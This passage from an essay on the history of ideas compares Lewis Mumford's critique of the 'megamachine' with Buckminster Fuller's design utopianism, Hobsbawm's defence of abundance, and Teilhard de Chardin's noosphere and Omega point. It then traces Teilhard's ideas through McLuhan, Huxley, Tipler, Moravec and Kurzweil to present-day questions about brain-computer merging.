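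Under Fuller's plan, people's losses would be mainly political. They would lose their separate states and, in the most important disputes, the power to outvote the experts. Mumford held that people must keep the final decision over their tools, but Fuller expected leaders to surrender it to computers "enthusiastically". Fuller did not say who would write the programs, how a citizen could challenge a result, or who could stop a fellowship once everyone depended on it. His plenty would become a bribe if the people who received it could no longer change the arrangements that supplied it.

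The US Marines bought about 300 of Fuller's domes, and the Air Force used them to shelter radar stations. When an interviewer asked him about this in 1972, Fuller replied that how people use tools "is not the responsibility of the inventor" (McCray 2016, *Life as a Verb*). That position is defensible for a man who designs roofs, but much harder to defend for someone who wants designers to take over the work of governments.

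### Hobsbawm's reply

The best case against Mumford on abundance is in the historian Eric Hobsbawm's 1970 review in The New York Review of Books. Mumford had written that the net gain from modern technology was much smaller than people supposed, once they subtracted waste, pollution and war. Hobsbawm answered that most of the world's population believed the opposite, with good reason. For all its achievements, the pre-industrial world had never abolished famine, acute poverty or early death on any large scale for any length of time. Between 1867 and 1870 a chain of famines stretched from India to Spain, and history books hardly mention it. He doubted that many Indians or Indonesians would worry about overabundance.

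This reply is powerful, and later history has strengthened it. Life expectancy in India was below fifty when Hobsbawm wrote and is now about seventy. Someone has to manufacture vaccines and keep them cold until they reach the village, so Mumford could be only partly right if he objected that vaccines and clean water do not require a megamachine.

Hobsbawm also complained that Mumford offered no alternative, only a change of heart. Mumford wanted fulfilling work, craftsmanship and quality in place of quantity, but unlike Fuller he had no plan for providing people with an income. Hobsbawm suspected that Mumford's wishes amounted to wanting to live "somewhere in Tuscany, but on an adequate income".

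But Hobsbawm's review does not support Fuller on politics. Hobsbawm thought it disastrous when policymakers and scientists really believed they could solve social problems the way engineers build bridges. He wrote that deciding how to use technology is a social and political choice, like deciding to support farm prices. On this point he and Mumford were closer to each other than either was to Fuller.

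### Houses and domes

Fuller's buildings are a fair test of his method because he meant them to show what design could do. His Dymaxion House of the late 1920s was to hang from a central mast, cost $3,000 and go up in a day. Factories never mass-produced it, though a later prototype stands in the Henry Ford Museum in Michigan. In the London Review of Books in 2008, Caleb Crain described early sketches in which airships bomb craters in the ground, fill them with concrete and lower the houses in. Fuller planned for one company to supply everything.

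The domes did much better. In 1956 a single plane carried one to a trade fair in Kabul, where one engineer and a group of untrained local people put it up in forty-eight hours. The Soviet and Chinese teams worked on their pavilions for weeks. Anker counts more than 300,000 domes by the time of Fuller's death.

Fuller's domes were mostly disappointing as homes. The one he lived in leaked, and his wife Anne could not hang pictures properly on its sloping walls. The dome he built for the Ford company also leaked, and it burned down in 1962 while workmen were sealing it with tar. Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* had promoted Fuller to the American counterculture, called domes "a massive, total failure" in 1994. According to Segal (2016), in *You Belong to the Universe*, Fuller dismissed such complaints as merely a matter of materials.

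Some owners would disagree with Brand. In New York Review of Architecture's *Dome Improvement*, Sam Kriss describes a retired oil worker who sat out a Louisiana hurricane in his dome. Neighbours who had lost their houses then came to apologise for laughing at the dome. Kriss also quotes Lloyd Kahn, who wrote two books on dome building before he gave up on domes, on the merits of right angles. Upright walls don't catch dust, and they make it easy to fit shelves or add a room.

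The dome made an excellent cover for a radar antenna, which needs only something light, strong and quick to erect. A family wants those qualities in a house too, but it also needs a place for the bath and another room when the next child arrives. Mumford's warning about systems fits this record well. His distinction between authoritarian and democratic technology fits it less neatly, because the dome was both. The Pentagon ordered domes by the hundred, while art students at Drop City in Colorado, who answered to nobody, built theirs by hand, some of them from the roofs of old cars.

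### What design can settle

Fuller and Mumford disagreed about whether design can settle questions of value and power, or only questions of supply. Fuller had a good argument for the wider claim. People rarely fight over air because there is enough of it, and he expected them to stop fighting over food and housing once there was enough of those too. Abundance does end some conflicts, but it cannot end those in which people want incompatible things. Fuller's own book contains two such conflicts.

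Fuller thought it absurd that people in India should starve while cattle wandered the streets as "sacred symbols of nonsense". He guessed that some ancient conqueror had invented the taboo to keep the beef for himself. Fuller's reasoning about protein is sound enough, but a Hindu's refusal to eat beef doesn't rest on a mistake about protein, and cheaper beef would not change his mind. A designer could respect the refusal and find the protein elsewhere, but only after accepting that the Hindu, not the designer, decides what counts as food.

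The other concerns money. Fuller complained that governments always said that clean air or fresh water from the sea "costs too much", then found many times the sum as soon as a war began. He was right, but this means that engineers already knew how to supply the water, and people lacked it because those who controlled the budget preferred to spend it on weapons.

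## Teilhard's noosphere and later hopes of merging with machines

Like Fuller, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was angry about budgets, and complained that all the pure research in the world received less money in a year than a single large warship. Unlike Fuller, who relied on designers to put this right, he relied on evolution, which he thought was drawing human minds together and towards God.

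Teilhard carried stretchers in the First World War and then spent about twenty years in China studying fossils, including the remains of Peking Man. His Jesuit superiors stopped him from teaching in France because of his views on original sin, and they never let him publish his main works. He obeyed, but left the manuscripts to a friend, since only living authors needed permission to publish. He wrote the most important of them, *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955), in Peking between 1938 and 1940, and it came out in the year he died. It describes humanity as a stage in the history of the universe.

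### Complexity and consciousness

Teilhard's argument starts from a pattern in natural history. Atoms combine into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals, some of which have brains. At each stage more parts work together in a tighter arrangement, and the animals with the most elaborate brains seem to be the most aware. Teilhard concluded that consciousness is "the specific effect of organised complexity". He inferred that even a molecule must have a trace of mind, too faint to detect, much as a slowly moving body gains too little mass to observe.

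Teilhard thought human beings crossed a threshold when they came not only to know things, as animals do, but to know that they know. People can therefore plan, foresee and share ideas, and he thought this had reversed the direction of evolution. Other groups of animals split into separate species, but humans spread over the whole planet and remained one species because migrants kept meeting and having children together. The shape of the Earth helped, because people and their ideas eventually meet on a globe, whereas on an endless plain people could have drifted apart forever.

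Teilhard de Chardin was right about the single species, but his general law is much weaker. In *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution* (1951), he proposed replacing Darwin's "fittest" with "most complex", as though matter tended towards elaborate arrangements. But natural selection favours complexity only where it helps. Tapeworms have lost the gut that their ancestors had, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years while staying small and simple.

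The biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition, thought Teilhard might have done better to call complexity a necessary condition of mind rather than its cause. Peter Medawar, another British biologist, was far ruder in a 1961 review. He objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "tension" as metaphors but treated them as if they kept their meanings from physics.

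### A brain for the Earth

Teilhard coined "noosphere" in 1925 as his word for the planetary layer of thought. He modelled it on "biosphere", a term that the geologist Eduard Suess invented and the Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky popularized. Vernadsky's lectures in Paris brought him into contact with Teilhard, according to the P2P Foundation.

Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), described the organs of this layer. He saw education as its heredity, because schools, libraries and museums pass on far more than genes could, and machines as its limbs. Other animals turned parts of their bodies into tools, such as hooves and pincers, and could not go back, whereas people made tools they could put down. Since each new machine depended on others, Teilhard thought that all the machines on Earth were coming to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism". He believed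 that radio and television already linked everyone, and that electronic computers, of which the world then had only a handful, were increasing the speed of thought.

Machines were freeing people from manual work, and Teilhard thought the unemployed should do research. He considered it a "biological absurdity" to find them new places among the machines. Fuller's fellowships for life rest on the same idea, though Fuller, unlike Teilhard, explained how he expected them to pay for themselves.

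Teilhard recognised the main difficulty with comparing society to a brain, which is that every member of a society thinks and a nerve cell does not. He admitted that humanity had not yet developed a centre of superhuman consciousness that could act for it as the "I" acts for a person. He pointed instead to ideas such as the atom and evolution, which no one could have worked out alone. That is true, but books, letters and scientific journals are enough to explain how people worked them out together. So the claim that a growing network brings a growing consciousness depends entirely on the law of complexity, and nobody has observed that law to hold above the level of the individual animal.

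### The Omega point

Teilhard called the end of this process the Omega point. He reasoned that minds that keep drawing closer must eventually reach a limit, since "every cone has an apex", although he allowed that this might take several million years. Humanity as a whole would then become self-aware, as each person already is, and would leave the dying planet to unite with God. *From Earth to Heaven* divides Teilhard's future into two stages, first an earthly society that any secular utopian might welcome and then the abandonment of the Earth.

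Teilhard argued that people can love only someone who exists now, and that they will not go on working for a future that ends in total extinction. He concluded that Omega must be more than the sum of human minds. It had to be personal, already present, and safe from the death of the universe. He thought that Christianity confirmed this. But these are reasons for wanting Omega to exist, and it may not exist even if people would give up without it.

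Teilhard also wavered about whether success was certain. He wrote that man must reach the goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". A few pages later he considered another ending, in which humanity splits in two over whether to accept Omega. In a postscript added about ten years later, he denied that success was "necessary, inevitable and certain".

### Mumford's objections

In the prologue to the 1967 volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (p. 4), Mumford wrote that even Teilhard's "seemingly benign interpretation" reads "the narrow technological rationalism of our own age" back into the whole of human history. He added that this interpretation ends in a state where human development stops. At Omega, in his account, nothing would remain of people's autonomous nature except organised intelligence, a "loveless and lifeless" layer of abstract mind.

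The complaint about history follows from Mumford's account of human origins, in which symbols came before tools. He thought early people had more mental energy than they needed to survive, and spent the excess on dreams, ritual and speech long before they developed complex tools. He cited Australian peoples with very simple tools but elaborate ceremonies and kinship rules, and the Maya, who mastered difficult mathematics without machines or draught animals.

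Teilhard was less guilty of this than Mumford supposed. In his account of human origins, the decisive event is the arrival of reflection, not the first stone tool. His picture of the future fits Mumford's criticism better. He looked forward to a world in which more money went to giant telescopes and atom smashers than to bombs, and he called the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine". He hardly mentioned painting or dancing. His friend Huxley remarked that Teilhard had not discussed the value of cultural variety in any detail, perhaps because he was more interested in scientific thought than in the arts.

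"Loveless", however, misdescribes what Teilhard wanted. He devoted a section of *The Phenomenon of Man* to love, which he considered the only force that could unite people without diminishing them. He also accepted the common-sense view that nobody can give himself to "an anonymous number". Mumford could have argued that the noosphere would be loveless whatever Teilhard wanted, but in this passage he only asserted it.

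Mumford came closer to an argument on page 228 of *The Pentagon of Power*, in a passage reprinted by McLuhan's New Sciences. He predicted that the controllers of the planetary megamachine would be its last victims. Once the megamachine was perfect, the human intelligence that had created it would be "completely absorbed — and thus eliminated". Man's final achievement would be "an ineffable electronic God", and Mumford named McLuhan, not Teilhard, as its chief living prophet. On pages 300–301 he extended the comparison with religion, calling skyscrapers, reactors and space rockets the pyramids of a new faith. He accepted that faith's miracles as genuine but rejected its claims to divinity.

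Mumford's electronic God resembles Teilhard's Omega because both stand at the end of history and gather in all human minds. But people build the electronic God, and it would presumably need electricity, whereas Omega exists before there are any machines and remains after the Earth is dead. Teilhard thought machines could bring people closer together and so closer to Omega. He also feared that humanity might seek fulfilment in itself instead of in something greater, and a religion of the network would be a good example of that.

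### Union and the anthill

Teilhard answered the charge that union would absorb the individual by arguing that "union differentiates". He rejected any pantheism in which a person dissolves like a drop in the ocean. In his view, the parts of an organised whole, such as the cells of a body or the members of a society, become more distinct as they unite. Lovers, he wrote, possess themselves most completely when they say they are lost in each other. He expected each consciousness to become more itself as it approached Omega.

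Teilhard admitted that unification had gone badly so far. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he described "the Million" in rank and file on the parade ground and standardised in the factory, and he complained that Communism and National Socialism had produced an anthill where he had hoped for brotherhood. Mumford could have written that passage, but Teilhard went on to suggest that totalitarianism distorted "something magnificent". In the 1947 essay he wrote approvingly of spiritual energy released by "a vast totalitarian mechanism", and assured his readers that the industrial system did not threaten to crush them. He may have meant little more than "all-embracing" by "totalitarian", but it was a strange word to choose less than two years after the fall of Hitler.

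Some of Teilhard's examples of union do not support him either. A liver cell is very different from a nerve cell, but neither can leave, and the body regularly destroys cells it no longer needs. Mumford's megamachine also gave people different roles, such as scribe, overseer and stone hauler. A person can therefore have a highly distinctive role and no say in anything. Lovers are a much better example, because they come together willingly and either can leave.

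Teilhard knew that people had to unite "centre to centre", as whole persons rather than as parts of a machine. But the mechanism he described does not favour this kind of union. Growing numbers and faster communications bring people into contact, and he conceded that people in contact mostly repel each other, like grains of powder that refuse to combine however hard one presses them. He relied on the attraction of a personal God to turn contact into love. But a shared belief in a personal God did not stop Catholics and Protestants from killing each other during the Thirty Years' War.

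In the 1951 essay Teilhard admitted that the rise of mass society had brought "a first wave of slavery" and levelling-down, but he dismissed these as superficial compared with the underlying growth of communication, research and knowledge. Mumford would have accepted that growth and asked who controlled it. Teilhard's mechanism could produce a closely connected planet with very little love in it, and his grounds for expecting anything better were mainly religious.

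### From Teilhard to the singularity

McLuhan drew openly on Teilhard in *The Gutenberg Galaxy*. He quoted Teilhard's claim that the discovery of electromagnetic waves had made each individual present "in every corner of the earth" at once, an idea very close to McLuhan's own global village. He also adopted the noosphere as a technological brain for the world. But he was not a disciple, and in the same book he remarked on Teilhard's uncritical enthusiasm.

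McLuhan, whom Mumford called the prophet of the electronic God, was a convert to Catholicism. He told *Playboy* in 1969 that a worldwide electronic consciousness could be a new interpretation of the mystical body of Christ. But in the same year he wrote privately to the philosopher Jacques Maritain that the electric world was a counterfeit of that body and a sign of the Antichrist. He added that the Prince of this World, the devil, was "a very great electric engineer".

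Huxley named transhumanism, or at least popularized the name, in a 1957 essay. The word now refers to the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Huxley meant something broader. He thought the human species could transcend itself by developing the possibilities of its own nature, and he had in mind better knowledge, health and education, not joining people to machines.

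Huxley and Teilhard had met in Paris in 1946, and Huxley acknowledged that Teilhard's writings and conversation had helped him a good deal. But he dated his own version of their central idea, that human history continues biological evolution in a new form, to 1913. He could not accept Teilhard's supernatural beliefs, and he worried that Teilhard sometimes seemed to welcome the merging of individuals. Their well-documented friendship does not show that transhumanism came from Teilhard.

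Teilhard's views on altering human biology were closer to the later movement's than those in Huxley's essay. He wrote that science might soon control heredity and influence the development of the brain, so that thought could improve "the thinking instrument itself". He also called for "a nobly human form of eugenics", for society as well as for individuals, but did not explain who would decide what was noble.

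The American physicist Frank Tipler openly borrowed Teilhard's term Omega Point in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), using it for the last moment of a collapsing universe. He argued that the collapse would provide unlimited energy for computing, which intelligent beings could use to resurrect everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes such a collapse look unlikely.

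The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil resemble Teilhard, but their arguments do not depend on him. In *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that reproduces a conscious patient's brain in a computer, one layer at a time, and removes each layer once its replacement works. At the end the skull is empty and the patient continues in the machine. Kurzweil argues from the falling price of computing power. He predicts a technological singularity around 2045, a period of machine-driven change so fast that it transforms human life, and he expects people to connect their brains to computers with microscopic devices. In the last stage of his history, intelligence spreads through the matter of the universe, which is almost the reverse of Teilhard's last stage, in which mind escapes from matter.

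Fuller stands at the edge of this company, because his plan to hand specialised work to computers leaves people and computers separate.

### Whether merging enlarges a person

Mumford (p. 228) and Kurzweil both expect intelligence to end up largely in machines. Mumford concluded that this would eliminate the human being, while Kurzweil thinks it will enlarge him.

Kurzweil bases his case on a view of personal identity, comparing a person to a river that keeps its pattern while its water changes. Because the body already replaces much of its material, he sees no point at which a person would cease to exist if surgeons replaced brain cells, a few at a time, with devices that did the same job. This is a good reply to Mumford's phrase "absorbed — and thus eliminated", since Mumford gave no reason in that passage why a mind should perish by becoming part of something larger.

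But the argument works only while the pattern stays much the same, and Kurzweil promises to expand human intelligence a millionfold, which is like widening a river until it becomes a sea. Teilhard tried to avoid this difficulty by insisting that each person keeps a centre of their own. Kurzweil has to show that the original mind would still be the centre of the expanded one when it makes up such a small part of it.

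Mumford regarded intelligence as one part of human nature, along with feeling, ritual and play, so he thought a vast increase in intelligence alone would leave people lopsided. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects the extra intelligence to improve music, jokes and love as well as mathematics. He may be right, and Mumford's argument does not rule it out.

Mumford's best point is about authority. Kurzweil treats the added machinery as part of its user, but most of it would be somewhere else, and somebody else would probably own it. If nine-tenths of a woman's thinking took place on a company's computers, the company could alter that thinking or cut her off from it. John Glenn could do without his automatic controls because he knew how to fly manually. But a merged person who disconnected would lose most of what she had become, and a more successful merger would be harder to leave.

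An ordinary supplier with a monthly charge would be enough to raise this objection, without an electronic God or even a central computer. The objection applies to only some ways of merging, since someone who owned all the machinery and could repair it would be much safer.

Most brain implants tried in patients so far have had a humbler purpose. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, then read it aloud in a voice modelled on his old one. The implant extends his powers in Mumford's sense, because he decides what to say. But the software also uses a statistical model of English to choose between likely words, so it already makes a small part of the choice for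 him.
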